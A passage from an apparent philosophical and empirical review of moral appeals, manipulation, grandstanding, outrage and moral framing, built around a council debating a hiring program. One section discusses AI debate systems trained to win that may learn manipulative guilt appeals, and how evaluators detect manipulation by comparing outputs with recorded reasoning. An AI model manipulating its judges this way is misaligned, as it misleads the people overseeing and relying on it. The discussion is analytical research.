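| **Accurate** (clerks reject 51 women) | The statistician shows both sets of figures and explains how she collected them. | The vendor has never looked at the figures. He has noticed that guilt moves this council and would say the same whatever they showed. |
| **Inaccurate** (clerks reject 65 women) | A retired teacher relies on an old report that put the clerks' figure at 51. She names the report and asks anyone with newer numbers to correct her. | The vendor has seen the new figures. He keeps them to himself and warns that he will give the newspaper the names of everyone who votes yes. |

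The vendor in the top row uses a true moral claim as a pretext, while the teacher sincerely makes a false one. If the council voted with the honest speakers and against the manipulative ones, it would get the comparison right in only two of the four cells. It would buy the worse program in the vendor's case because it was voting against a manipulative speaker, and turn down the better one in the teacher's case because it respected the teacher's sincerity.

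The accounts differ on the top right cell. The vendor is indifferent to whether he is giving the councillors a reason, so he is manipulative on Klenk's account. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy would also exclude what he says, because they prohibit appeals to reasons the speaker doesn't accept. By Hanna's standard, he may have done nothing manipulative as long as the councillors end up with a true belief and about the right amount of concern, even if he achieved that by luck.

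Sincerity alone doesn't make an appeal honest either. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes someone who argues for a thesis she believes to be true and justified, but deliberately leaves out correct information because she fears it would mislead her listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The statistician would fit this description if she knew of a pilot test with 40 applicants that found no gap, rightly thought it too small to mean anything, and left it out in case the council made too much of it. Her conclusion would be accurate and her motive decent, but the councillors might reasonably feel managed. She could have avoided this by mentioning the pilot and explaining why it was too small.

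### What a motive is evidence of

In 1823 Liverpool newspapers printed an exchange of letters about slavery between two local merchants. James Cropper, a Quaker, opposed slavery and imported sugar from India, which competed with sugar that enslaved people grew in the West Indies. John Gladstone owned plantations there and defended the system. Cropper's opponents correctly pointed out that he stood to gain if his campaign succeeded, but Gladstone had money at stake too. A financial interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, since both men had one and they couldn't both be wrong about whether the enslaved people should be freed.

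It is a mistake to infer that a claim is false from the speaker's motive for making it, and logicians treat this inference as a form of *ad hominem* argument. The motive does affect how much evidence the speaker's word provides. Suppose the chair thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the program is unfair. If the statistician would raise the alarm about 80% of unfair programs and 10% of fair ones, her warning is eight times as likely if this program is unfair, and the chair's estimate should rise to two in three. If the vendor would attack any rival program, fair or not, his attack is equally likely either way, so the estimate should stay at one in five rather than fall.

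The vendor's motive is a reason to give his unsupported claims no weight, but it doesn't affect an argument or a table of figures that the council can check for itself. He would surely have shown good figures if he had them, so the lack of figures may count slightly against his claim, whatever his motive. His interest also suggests what he may have left out, such as his own product's rejection rates. It also makes it likely that he will stop campaigning for fair hiring once he has the contract.

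Courts sometimes have to examine sincerity, but in ordinary argument it is usually better to answer the claim. *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* suggests that most norms for moral discussion should involve responding to the content of moral claims instead of guessing at motives. Questioning someone's motives can also be a way of avoiding the subject. In *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?*, Levy points out that calling someone a virtue signaller moves attention from the target of the moral claim to the person making it, which is what accusers say virtue signallers do.

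### Grandstanding and Levy's reply

People most often suspect vanity as the motive for moral talk. In *Moral Grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2016) say that someone grandstands when she contributes to public moral discussion in large part because she wants others to think her morally respectable. She may have other motives too, but her wish for recognition only has to be strong enough that she would be disappointed to learn nobody thought better of her.

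"Moral Grandstanding" describes five forms that grandstanding typically takes. In "piling on", people repeat what others have already said to show that they are on the right side. In "ramping up", each person makes a stronger moral claim than the last, so that one calls for a senator's censure, the next for her removal and a third for criminal charges. Others display excessive outrage, or declare that their view is too obvious to need a defence. The fifth form, "trumping up", is insisting on a moral problem where there is none, for instance by finding an insult to the unemployed in the program's blue logo. The speaker hopes to seem more perceptive than others. This form is the closest to a false moralization of a practical question.

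Tosi and Warmke count a moral concern as trumped up only if other people are correct to see no problem. *Grandstanding*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes trumping up as moralizing a previously non-moral issue. By that definition, an abolitionist who wanted admiration would have been trumping up a concern when he condemned the slave trade to people who had thought of it as ordinary commerce. Tosi and Warmke's stricter definition avoids this result, but it requires anyone who calls a concern trumped up to decide first that the concern has no basis, and the speaker's vanity isn't enough to establish that.

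According to Tosi and Warmke, grandstanding makes people cynical about moral talk, wears out their capacity for outrage, and pushes groups towards extreme views. They also think it disrespects others, because the grandstander exploits moral talk, which works only because most people don't use it for self-promotion. In *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* (2021), they argue that it also leaves people less free to entertain unorthodox ideas. They concede in the earlier paper that grandstanders sometimes draw attention to a neglected problem or give a divided group something to rally around. For much of their case about harm, they predict the effects of grandstanding from general findings in social psychology, such as people's tendency to adjust their views to compare well with others, rather than citing measurements of those effects.

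Levy disputes the premise that the main purpose of public moral talk is to improve people's beliefs or the world. He thinks another purpose is to show that the speaker can be trusted to cooperate. Religious believers show this by fasting and tithing, which are hard to fake, and early Quaker businessmen may have trusted one another partly for this reason. Levy also doubts that a wish to look good makes people hypocrites. In an experiment by Jillian Jordan and David Rand, participants reported less outrage at a wrong when they had a better way to signal their virtue. Because their answers were anonymous, Levy concludes that concern for reputation helps shape outrage that people really feel.

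In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill set out and then criticize another of Levy's arguments, that signalling virtue gives listeners higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable the processes behind a belief are. A stranger who gives confident directions to the railway station is a better guide than one who hesitates. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one calculates that each owes $43 while the other gets $45, and several other people also get $43, the friend who got $45 should doubt her figure. In the same way, Levy argues, when many people condemn something with conviction, their numbers and confidence are some reason to think they are right.

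Fanciullo and Hill answer that the people checking the bill want the right total, while virtue signallers want admiration, and seeking it may not lead them to the truth. They may also be feigning confidence. They are also not independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence, just as three people who add up the bill on the same broken calculator provide only one check. Levy himself accepts that the signals must be mostly honest to count as evidence. Fanciullo and Hill add that people can express a moral commitment without seeking credit for it, and that doing so would by itself provide whatever evidence there is. Evan Westra argues that the desire for credit gets more people to speak up, as it may have done in the shaming of frequent flyers. Fanciullo and Hill reply that the same desire could spread a bad norm just as quickly.

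The point about independence seems the strongest, though it isn't specific to vanity, since busy or timid people copy others as readily as vain ones do. If nine councillors say in turn that they share the statistician's concern, the chair learns little from the last eight unless they examined the figures themselves. The chair would learn more by asking each of the nine what they had checked. The Zwarte Piet experiments by D'Amore and colleagues suggested that people can become more morally convinced because of how their opponents behave, so confidence is a poor guide too. Levy is right that a chorus of condemnation can be evidence, but it is often weak evidence.

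### When the speaker is trained to win

In the AI debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, each system learns to maximize its chance of winning. Roughly, training strengthens whatever has tended to persuade judges, so a debater makes every appeal for its effect. A judge therefore can't pick out the manipulative appeals by their motive. If she counts an appeal as manipulative when the debater would not have made it unless it helped to win, she must count an accurate report of the rejection rates as manipulative, along with the claim that the program's supporters have no conscience. If she looks instead for an ulterior motive, such as a sale or a wish for admiration, a debater with no such motive passes the test however guilty it tries to make her feel. It doesn't even conceal that it is trying to win, since she knows the rules.

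The encyclopedia lists several ways to decide whether a system that may lack intentions can manipulate. One could say that manipulation never requires an intention, that it always does and so machines cannot manipulate, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also look for a lack of concern, in the system or its designers, about how the influence works.

Some of the accounts need little change. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition can apply to any influence that the judge doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice, though it still misses open appeals to guilt. The pressure account also applies if pressure means a bad consequence for the judge. A debater cannot withdraw its friendship, but it can tell her that ruling for the other side will make her complicit, or that the public will despise her. The trickery account applies if the test is whether her guilt is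 actually out of proportion. Anne Barnhill's version allows this test because it defines manipulation by how the target falls short and doesn't mention intention. But to apply the test, the judge would have to know how much guilt is appropriate, and therefore what the moral stakes are.

Noggle's 1996 version is harder to apply because it depends on what the speaker believes. Researchers who test language models have kept similar conditions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, so its definition requires some equivalent of deliberateness. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, compares what a model says with its recorded thoughts. One of its rules counts specific false data as fabrication if those thoughts contain no solid evidence for it.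 This is a sensible substitute for asking what a speaker believes, but it works only if the recorded thoughts reflect what produced the statement. A debater could also learn that appeals to guilt win debates and never record a thought about it.

Klenk's account seems suited to this problem, but it may help a judge no more than the motive test does. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends the idea of non-accidental influence to recommender systems and generative AI by asking what a system optimizes for. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* argues that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because the algorithms don't intend their means of influence to reveal users' reasons. A debater optimizes for winning. If that makes it indifferent to reasons, everything it says is manipulative, and the judge can't use the account to tell one of its moral appeals from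 another.

But a debater optimized to win may not be indifferent to real reasons. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case debaters would win mainly by bringing out real reasons. If judges rewarded only appeals that brought out such reasons, optimizing for winning would in effect mean optimizing for revealing them, and it would be odd to call the debater indifferent. So whether a debater is indifferent depends partly on its judges. It may also depend on the kind of appeal, since judges might reward figures only when they are correct but reward appeals to guilt whether or not the guilt is warranted.

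An experimenter could check this without assuming that the debater intends anything. She could run the debate twice, giving the debater clerks' records that show 51 of every hundred qualified women rejected in one version and 65 in the other, and compare how often it says that supporters of the program have no conscience. If the rate is the same, the accusation doesn't depend on a difference that matters to the moral question. This would show only indifference to the facts, and nothing about a dispute over principle, such as whether an unintended gap wrongs anyone.

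The designers, at least, have intentions and can be careful or careless. If they learned from such an experiment that their judges reward appeals to guilt regardless of what the records show, and kept training the debater on those judges' verdicts, they would be responsible for the debater's later guilt trips, even if they had written none themselves.

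## What moral outrage does for norms and collective action

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral violation, together with a wish to see it condemned or punished. Groups depend on it, even though vendors can exploit it and vain people can fake it. Suppose the council adopts a rule against unfair screening, and a department head quietly ignores it to save time. Somebody has to complain, but whoever does may lose a friend or a promotion, while everyone who wanted the rule benefits. If they all think only of their own interests, each will leave the complaining to someone else, and the rule will soon have no effect.

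### Paying to punish

Economists study this problem with public-goods games. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had 240 students play one in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a common project. Each invested unit paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, so the group gained but the investor lost. If all four invested everything, each finished with 32 units. If one kept his 20 while the others invested theirs, he finished with 44 and they got 24 each.

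In six of the twelve rounds, players could also pay to punish each other, and each unit they spent took three from the person they punished. By spending a total of four units, the three investors could cancel the 12 that a free rider gained by keeping his money. But nobody met the same person twice, so if the free rider reformed, only his later groups would benefit. A purely selfish player would therefore never punish, yet 84% of the players did so at least once, and they mostly punished people who had invested less than average. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment and rose over the rounds with it.

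Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free riders led people to punish. When they asked students to imagine a group in which three members had invested between 14 and 18 units and the fourth only 2, nearly half rated their anger at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale. If anger is the cause, it works by making the punisher want to see the free rider lose, so he gets something he wants for his money. But the experiment didn't make some players angrier than others and compare them, so its evidence that punishment raises contributions is much stronger than its evidence that anger produces punishment.

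Punishment can also sustain bad norms. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, a mathematical model in which punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, provided people also punish those who fail to punish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar public-goods game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had.

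### What onlookers learn

People who punish selfishness may recover some of what they lose by it if others are watching. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, model how this could work. They assume that people with reason to be trustworthy lose less, on balance, by punishing selfishness. Suppose punishing someone costs $5 and earns trust worth $4. A person who expects to deal with the group for years might get $3 back, because discouraging selfishness protects those dealings. Her net cost is $2, less than the trust is worth, so she gains by punishing. Someone who plans to cheat and leave would pay the full $5, so he doesn't punish. Onlookers can then reasonably trust punishers more than people who stand by.

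Jordan and colleagues tested the model with real money. One player saw another act selfishly towards a third and could pay to punish the selfish player. A new player then decided how much money to entrust to the first, who chose how much of it to return. Players trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. But when the first player could pay to help the victim instead, fewer people punished, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness, while helping remained a strong one. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) reached a similar result in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, across 24 studies with 21,296 participants. People, even those inclined to punish, preferred to cooperate with someone who compensated victims than with someone who punished offenders. A councillor who arranges a second review for rejected applicants may therefore earn more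 trust than one who denounces the program's supporters.

Whichever she does, onlookers learn about her and not about the program.

People who punish alone also run risks, since others may dislike them for it, and punishing is less of a burden on each person when many join in. But anyone who knows that others are ready to punish may be tempted to leave it to them. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, suggest that outrage counteracts this temptation. If people become angrier when they think others condemn an act too, they will want to join in when the burden on each person is smallest. The paper reports three studies in Japan.

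In the first study, 237 undergraduates each read 15 of 30 descriptions of people breaking norms, for example by downloading music illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. They rated their own emotions and estimated what share of Japanese citizens would condemn the person. Across the 30 descriptions, average estimated condemnation had a correlation of 0.78 with outrage, 0.58 with disgust and −0.74 with empathy for the offender. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Differences in how bad the acts were may explain much of this, since worse acts could attract both more outrage and more condemnation. So Konishi and colleagues subtracted each description's average estimate from the individual students' estimates. Students who expected more condemnation of an act than their fellow students did still tended to be more outraged by it.

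In the second study, an experiment, 102 undergraduates were told that most earlier participants had thought an act "extremely bad", or that most had thought it "not terribly bad", or were told nothing, and were asked not to conform. Participants felt more outrage and were more willing to fine the offender when they believed that others had condemned the act. But the information had no significant effect on disgust or empathy, or on whether they would tell the offender that he had dropped his wallet. The effect on outrage was also small, with the information accounting for roughly 2% of the variation, compared with 33% for whether the act was milder or more serious. Because the main analysis compared the "extremely bad" version with the "not terribly bad" one, it can't show whether hearing of others' condemnation raised outrage or hearing of their indifference lowered it.

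In the third study, 687 adults described a real violation they had witnessed but not been directly involved in. The correlation between expected condemnation and outrage was only 0.27. People who felt more outrage were more likely to have intervened, though often just by calling the police. On average, those who intervened said restoring fairness mattered more to them than punishing anyone.

Together, the studies suggest that people adjust their outrage somewhat to what they think others feel. This would help a group act together, but it is another reason why widespread condemnation is weak evidence that the moral stakes are real.

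### From conviction to protest

Punishing a free rider usually takes a few people, but changing a law or a company's policy may take thousands. Psychologists define collective action as what people do together on behalf of a group or cause, such as marching, striking or signing petitions. *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) combined 1,235 results from 403 samples, with 123,707 participants. All four motives it examined predicted collective action: identification with a group, a sense of injustice, belief that the group can succeed, and morality. Moral conviction was among the strongest specific motives.

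*Social movements and collective behavior*, a later review by da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023), reports the original paper's correlation between moral conviction or obligation and protest as 0.36, based on 36 studies and 24,708 people. The original paper's online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, supports the correlation. It gives 0.36 both for what people did and for what they intended or supported, though only 10 of these 83 results concern actual behaviour, including self-reported behaviour. Because the supplement counts results, and one study can supply several, its totals cannot confirm or contradict the figure of 36 studies. In its tally by country, only four of about 80 results on morality came from places coded as non-Western.

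A correlation of 0.36 is respectable in this field, but it means that differences in moral conviction account for about 13% of the differences in collective action. It also doesn't show that conviction makes people protest. Someone who marches because her friends are going may come home more convinced, or a third factor, such as belonging to a union, may lead people both to care and to march. The best evidence against these alternatives comes from only eight results that, according to the supplement, allow a causal interpretation. Their average correlation was 0.44, so conviction probably does cause some collective action.

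Conviction also differs from obligation, since a person can be certain that the program is unjust without feeling that she herself has to do anything about it. *The Importance of Protesters' Morals* found that moral obligation was distinct from both moral conviction and moral norms, and proposed that people move from norm to conviction to obligation, with obligation closest to action. This may help explain why many people who think a practice is wrong don't protest against it.

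Even proof that conviction leads people to act would not show that their cause is good, because people on opposite sides of a dispute can be equally convinced. Milne, Kristofferson and Goode (2025), in *Retributive Philanthropy*, studied people who give to charity in order to punish someone. Over 82,000 people gave to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, in the name of Mike Pence, the American vice president, who opposed it on moral grounds. In one experiment, left-wing participants rated their likelihood of making such a donation at 3.49 on average when someone had violated a left-wing norm and 2.07 when someone had violated a right-wing one. Right-wing participants averaged 1.90 and 3.85, respectively. The wish to punish motivated giving in much the same way on both sides, though at most one side can be right on many of the questions that divide them.

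Moral conviction may also help people accept risks. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026) lists it among four factors common to theories of collective action, and says it strengthens the drive to act even when the risks are high. However, in the supplement to Agostini and van Zomeren's paper, the correlation between morality and collective action is weaker for measures that included violent action (0.19) than for those that did not (0.37).

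### Does outrage work online?

In *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued that their field had paid too much attention to the harm outrage does between individuals. They pointed to research on relations between groups, which had found that outrage can move people to act together against injustice. William Brady and Molly Crockett replied in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* (2019). They doubted that these benefits carry over to social media, where platforms make outrage easy to express and reward it. Spring and her colleagues responded in *Asking Different Questions About Outrage*.

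The two sides seem to have been asking different questions. Outrage could lead individuals to protest, as Spring and colleagues stressed, and still achieve less when platforms deliver it in enormous quantities. Research on signalling gives a reason to expect this weaker effect. In Jordan and colleagues' model, punishing others is a sign of trustworthiness because untrustworthy people find it too burdensome. Anyone can share an angry post in a second, so others should learn very little about a person from it. Exceptions include an employee who criticizes her company under her own name.

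An angry reply that might seem fair by itself may also look like bullying when many people post similar ones. Across six studies in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed 3,377 people racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts with angry replies and asked what they thought of one person who had replied. Participants thought worse of that person when many others had replied in the same way, because the crowd made them feel more sympathy for the offender.

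This may be compatible with the finding by Konishi and colleagues that participants became more outraged when they believed others condemned an act. Those participants read a summary of what others thought and did not see anyone attack the offender. Perhaps people want to know that others agree with them but don't want to see everyone condemning the offender at once. If so, a campaign might do better to publish the number of people who object than to display all their objections.

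Online readers may also misjudge how angry other people are. For *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users, shortly after they posted, how much outrage they had felt, then asked other people to judge it from the posts. The readers systematically overestimated it, especially those who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In further experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the outrage of whole groups and thought those groups more hostile and extreme. A program trained on readers' judgments to detect outrage would learn to overestimate it too.

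Platforms contribute to this by choosing which posts people see. In a 2025 experiment on Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts the site's ranking algorithm chose for users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to political opponents, although users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

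If people adjust their outrage to what they believe others feel, and overestimate how angry others are, outrage could grow without anyone learning anything new about the offence. This remains a conjecture because none of these studies followed the whole process. Nor do they show that online outrage is useless, since the Planned Parenthood donors did send money. But the number of angry posts is a poor measure of how many people are angry, and an even worse measure of how many will act.

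### Lynching in Mexico City

Outrage can sustain violent norms. Nussio (2023), in *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, studied support for lynching in Mexico City, where the word usually means a crowd beating a suspected thief and only a minority of cases end in death. Participants often say they are defending their neighbourhood and doing justice, in a city where many regard the police and courts as corrupt or ineffective.

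Interviewers described to a representative sample of 2,183 adults a typical case in which a thief robs a woman at knifepoint, a passer-by disarms him, and a crowd gathers, insults him and punishes him. About 71% of respondents agreed with the crowd, 45% said they would join in, and nearly 10% said they had taken part in something similar. Respondents who felt anger or a similar emotion towards the thief were more likely to support the crowd, and those who felt compassion were less likely to.

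Nussio also found that people who put loyalty, authority and purity ahead of avoiding harm and treating people fairly were more willing to join a lynching. The link with having actually taken part was weaker, and in the stricter of two analyses Nussio couldn't confidently distinguish it from zero. He did not try to change anyone's values, so the survey can't establish that they cause the violence. But his findings are consistent with da Costa and colleagues' account of lynchings in the United States, where the killers believed their actions were moral and just while using lynchings to keep Black people in a subordinate position.

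An experiment in Nussio's survey points the other way. A random half of the respondents answered 38 questions about their moral beliefs before they heard about the thief, and the rest answered them afterwards. Willingness to take part averaged 2.15 on a four-point scale in the first group and 2.42 in the second, and 20.6% of the first group expressed compassion or a similar feeling for the thief, against 13.7% of the second. The questions covered loyalty and authority as well as harm, and did not tell anyone what was right. The effect appeared both in people with strongly group-oriented values and in others. So although a person's moral beliefs may support violence, being asked to think about morality in general restrains it. A speaker who shouts that the thief has violated the neighbourhood is unlikely to have the same restraining effect.

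### Useful, fitting and true

A thief has done something wrong, and people have good reason to be angry with him. It doesn't follow that a crowd may beat him, or that beating him will make the streets safer. People arguing about outrage often confuse claims like these. They defend a campaign by saying the anger behind it is understandable, or dismiss a grievance because the anger does no good.

In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan distinguishes whether anger is prudent from whether it is apt, or fitting. Critics of angry political movements often say that their anger is counterproductive because it alienates potential allies and provokes a backlash. Srinivasan argues that even when this is true, it shows only that the anger is imprudent. Whether the anger is apt depends on whether people are angry because of a real moral violation and in proportion to it. Similarly,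 a joke told at a funeral can be funny even though nobody ought to laugh.

Srinivasan argues that victims of injustice often have to choose between responding to it as it deserves and doing what will improve their situation. Having to make this choice is a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice. A critic could answer that a movement's first duty is to the people it might help, so its members should control their anger if it gets in the way. Srinivasan could accept this advice, since she doesn't conclude that people should always express fitting anger. But she rejects the inference that the members had nothing to be angry about.

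Her account may seem to make fittingness depend on truth, since anger at a violation that never happened isn't apt. But anger and the claim someone makes with it can be about different things. In the council's case, let the moral claim be that buying the program would treat qualified women less fairly than keeping the clerks. With the same figures and assumptions as before, that claim is true if the clerks reject 51 of every 100 qualified women and false if they reject 65, since the program rejects 60. Each of the three claims can then hold without the other two:

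- **Only the moral claim is true.** The clerks reject 51 women. A man who cares nothing about the gap is furious with the budget officer for interrupting him, and screams at him that the program is unfair to women. His anger has the wrong object and is out of all proportion, and it pushes two undecided councillors into voting for the program.
- **The outrage is only fitting.** The clerks reject 65 women. A qualified applicant in a town that already uses the program learns about its ten-point gap and is angry about it. She has every reason to be. But when she tells the council that keeping the clerks would be fairer, she is mistaken, and if the council listens to her, more women lose their chance.
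- **The outrage is only useful.** The clerks reject 65 women. A rumour spreads that the program's designer boasted of keeping women out, which he never did. The protesters are wrong about him and wrong that the clerks are fairer. But the protest frightens the council into auditing all its hiring, and it finds and corrects the clerks' larger gap.

Most experiments on outrage concern the last of these qualities. They measure whether people punish, trust, donate or march, and a false belief can lead people to do any of these. In *Misinformation Exploits Outrage to Spread Online* (2024), Killian McLoughlin and colleagues found that outrage encouraged people to share misinformation at least as strongly as it encouraged them to share trustworthy news. Usefulness also depends on the goal. The outrage that helps a charity raise money may make its supporters less willing to compromise. Beating a thief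 can satisfy a crowd, but it doesn't protect his next victim if he had no choice but to steal.

An angry public gallery is therefore a reason for the council chair to find out what people are angry about. If they have mainly seen each other's posts, she has learned that a protest is likely, but very little about whether the program is unfair.

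## How moral framing affects judgment and compromise

The statistician might turn the council against the program by arguing either that it is unfair or that it wastes candidates. But the two arguments could leave the councillors thinking about the program differently, and the difference might show a week later, when a colleague suggests a compromise, such as buying it for only two departments.

### Moral and practical messages

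*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) compared moral and nonmoral messages in three experiments with American adults. In the first, 2,151 people read a neutral description of a crime-surveillance technology, then rated their support for it and their moral conviction about it. A week later, each person read one of four messages, assigned at random. The control message repeated the description. The other three added disadvantages and a factual example. Two of these were moral, one about harm and misuse and the other about intrusion and lost liberty. The third was nonmoral and dealt with expense and inefficiency. Everyone then rated their support and moral conviction again.

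The second experiment (1,590 people) used the same design but was about a hiring algorithm, and its one moral message covered both harm and bias. The third gave 1,015 people the hiring messages in a single session, without earlier ratings, and added several measures of compromise.

The table compares each message with the control message. Each figure (*d*) is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

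| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1: surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1: surveillance | Nonmoral | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2: hiring | Moral | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2: hiring | Nonmoral | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: hiring | Moral | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3: hiring | Nonmoral | −0.67 | −0.20 |

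Every message turned people against the technology, and the moral and nonmoral ones did so to a similar degree. But the moral messages increased moral conviction, while the nonmoral ones decreased it. The largest increase, 0.55, means a random reader of the moral message had about a 65% chance of reporting more conviction than a random control reader, where 50% would mean no effect. The decreases were smaller, and chance alone could fairly easily have produced the one in the first experiment (p = .08).

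The main analyses of the first experiment were also exploratory. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had designed it to test whether people who cared most about liberty would respond best to the liberty message, and people who cared most about harm to the harm message, but they found no such pattern. They registered their predictions about moral conviction before running the other two experiments, and the results of both supported those predictions, so the finding doesn't depend on the first experiment.

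Participants began with some moral conviction about their views, averaging between 4.65 and 5 on a seven-point scale, so the moral messages produced what Rhee's review calls amplification more than recognition. The length of a message may also matter. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Van Zant and Moore used very brief messages and found no difference in moralization between moral and pragmatic ones. A councillor who merely uses the word "unfair" in a speech about software may therefore not moralize listeners' views.

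The two messages gave people different facts, whereas the statistician could put the same facts into different words. People who read the moral message learned that hiring algorithms can be biased, and people who read the nonmoral one learned that they can be expensive. So the rise in conviction may simply show that people had learned of a moral reason. The fall may be just as reasonable. People were asked how much their position had to do with their beliefs about right and wrong, and someone who now opposes the algorithm mainly because of its price answers accurately if she says "not much", even if she still cares about unfairness as much as she did before.

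Emotions may help explain the rise. In both hiring experiments, the moral message produced more anger and disgust than the control message did, while the nonmoral message did not. People who felt more disgust also reported more conviction in both experiments, but anger was linked to conviction only in the second. In the third experiment, the nonmoral message led people to think more about financial cost, and people who thought more about it reported less conviction. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. They did not vary disgust separately from the message, so disgust may accompany moralization without causing it, as may also have been true of Rozin and colleagues' vegetarians.

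### Refusing to compromise

The third experiment included a game with real money. After learning that a partner held the opposite view, each participant chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none. The two had a deal only if they chose the same policy, and the policy determined how much each earned. The researchers measured compromise by the share of the payoff that a participant's choice would give the partner.

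People who read the moral message compromised less than those who read the control message (d = −0.16, p = .038). There is about a 54 to 55% chance that a random person from the moral group compromised less than a random person from the control group. This estimate assumes bell-shaped distributions, which only roughly fit a choice among six policies. An effect this small would go unnoticed in a council chamber, though it could occasionally decide a close vote.

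The nonmoral message didn't make people more willing to compromise than the control message did. Kodapanakkal and colleagues don't report a direct test of the moral message against the nonmoral one in the game, and their estimates for the two differ by only about 0.10. So the game doesn't show that the council would compromise more if the statistician talked about waste instead of unfairness.

For the other measures, participants read about two candidates for mayor who both agreed with them about the algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that didn't support their shared position, while the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants then read about two managers who differed in the same way.

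The moral message increased support for the uncompromising candidate compared with the control message (d = 0.22) and the nonmoral one (d = 0.16). It also made people more willing to work with the uncompromising manager than the control message did (d = 0.15). The difference from the nonmoral message was almost as large but not statistically significant. Support for the compromising candidate hardly depended on the message. People were less willing to work with the compromising manager after the moral message than after the nonmoral one (d = −0.25), but the nonmoral message did not make them more willing than the control did.

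Including the game, there were ten comparisons, and five met the usual 5% standard for significance. Three of those five only just met it, and an occasional result like that can arise by chance among ten comparisons. They all point the same way, though, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. The evidence that moral messages raise conviction is considerably stronger, because it comes from three experiments and includes larger effects.

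It's also uncertain whether moral conviction made people less willing to compromise. The moral message made them more certain of their position as well, and made it more important and central to them. The nonmoral message increased certainty but had no significant effect on importance or centrality. A councillor might therefore refuse a deal because the issue now matters more to her, whether or not she thinks of it as moral.

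In his 2014 doctoral dissertation, *No Compromise*, part of which became a 2017 article of the same name, Ryan found that people can hold intense attitudes and still accept compromise, but that those with moral conviction tend to oppose compromises and punish politicians who make them. In one study, people with moral conviction gave up money to prevent a group they disliked from gaining. Ryan compared people who already differed in conviction, so he couldn't rule out that other differences between them explained the results. Kodapanakkal and colleagues adapted their bargaining game from *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (2020), by Andrew Delton, Peter DeScioli and Ryan, and also cite that paper as evidence that people with strong moral convictions compromise less.

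Ryan also found that the topic doesn't determine who will be unwilling to compromise. Some people moralize Social Security reform, which political scientists usually class as an economic issue, and some don't moralize stem cell research. So even when the agenda lists only a software purchase, a council chair may find that some councillors moralize it and resist compromise.

### Distrusting people who disagree

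In *Varieties of Values*, Jung and Clifford (2024) asked 863 Americans how far their responses to statements about 21 values reflected their beliefs about right and wrong. Each person rated six statements. Among people who endorsed a value, care for others scored highest, at 4.25 on a five-point scale, followed by fairness at 4.18. Power scored lowest, at 2.92, and achievement only slightly higher. The statistician therefore appeals to a value that Americans moralize much more when she calls the program unfair than when she says it fails to pick the best performers.

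Participants then rated imaginary people who differed at random in age, job, religion, party and other details, and in whether they shared the participant's view of a value. Disagreement about the value lowered the ratings more than any other detail did, including party, and it lowered them further when the participant held the value with greater moral conviction. In the regression results in Jung and Clifford's *Online Appendix for "Varieties of Values"*, disagreement reduced liking about twice as much at the highest level of conviction as at the lowest, willingness to have the person as a neighbour about three times as much, and trust more than four times as much.

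The researchers varied disagreement at random but only measured conviction, so participants with strong convictions may have differed in other ways. The conclusion stayed the same when the researchers controlled for how strongly participants endorsed or rejected the value.

Some of this distrust is sensible. One of the statements was "It is important to me to never be cruel", and it is wise to be wary of a person who rejects it. But councillors who disagree about the program may all care about fairness and differ only over whether the statistician's sample is large enough. The vendor's remark about conscience presents that disagreement as one about values. If his listeners believe him, they may distrust colleagues who share their values, which will make it harder to reach a deal with them.

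### Advocates who persuade themselves

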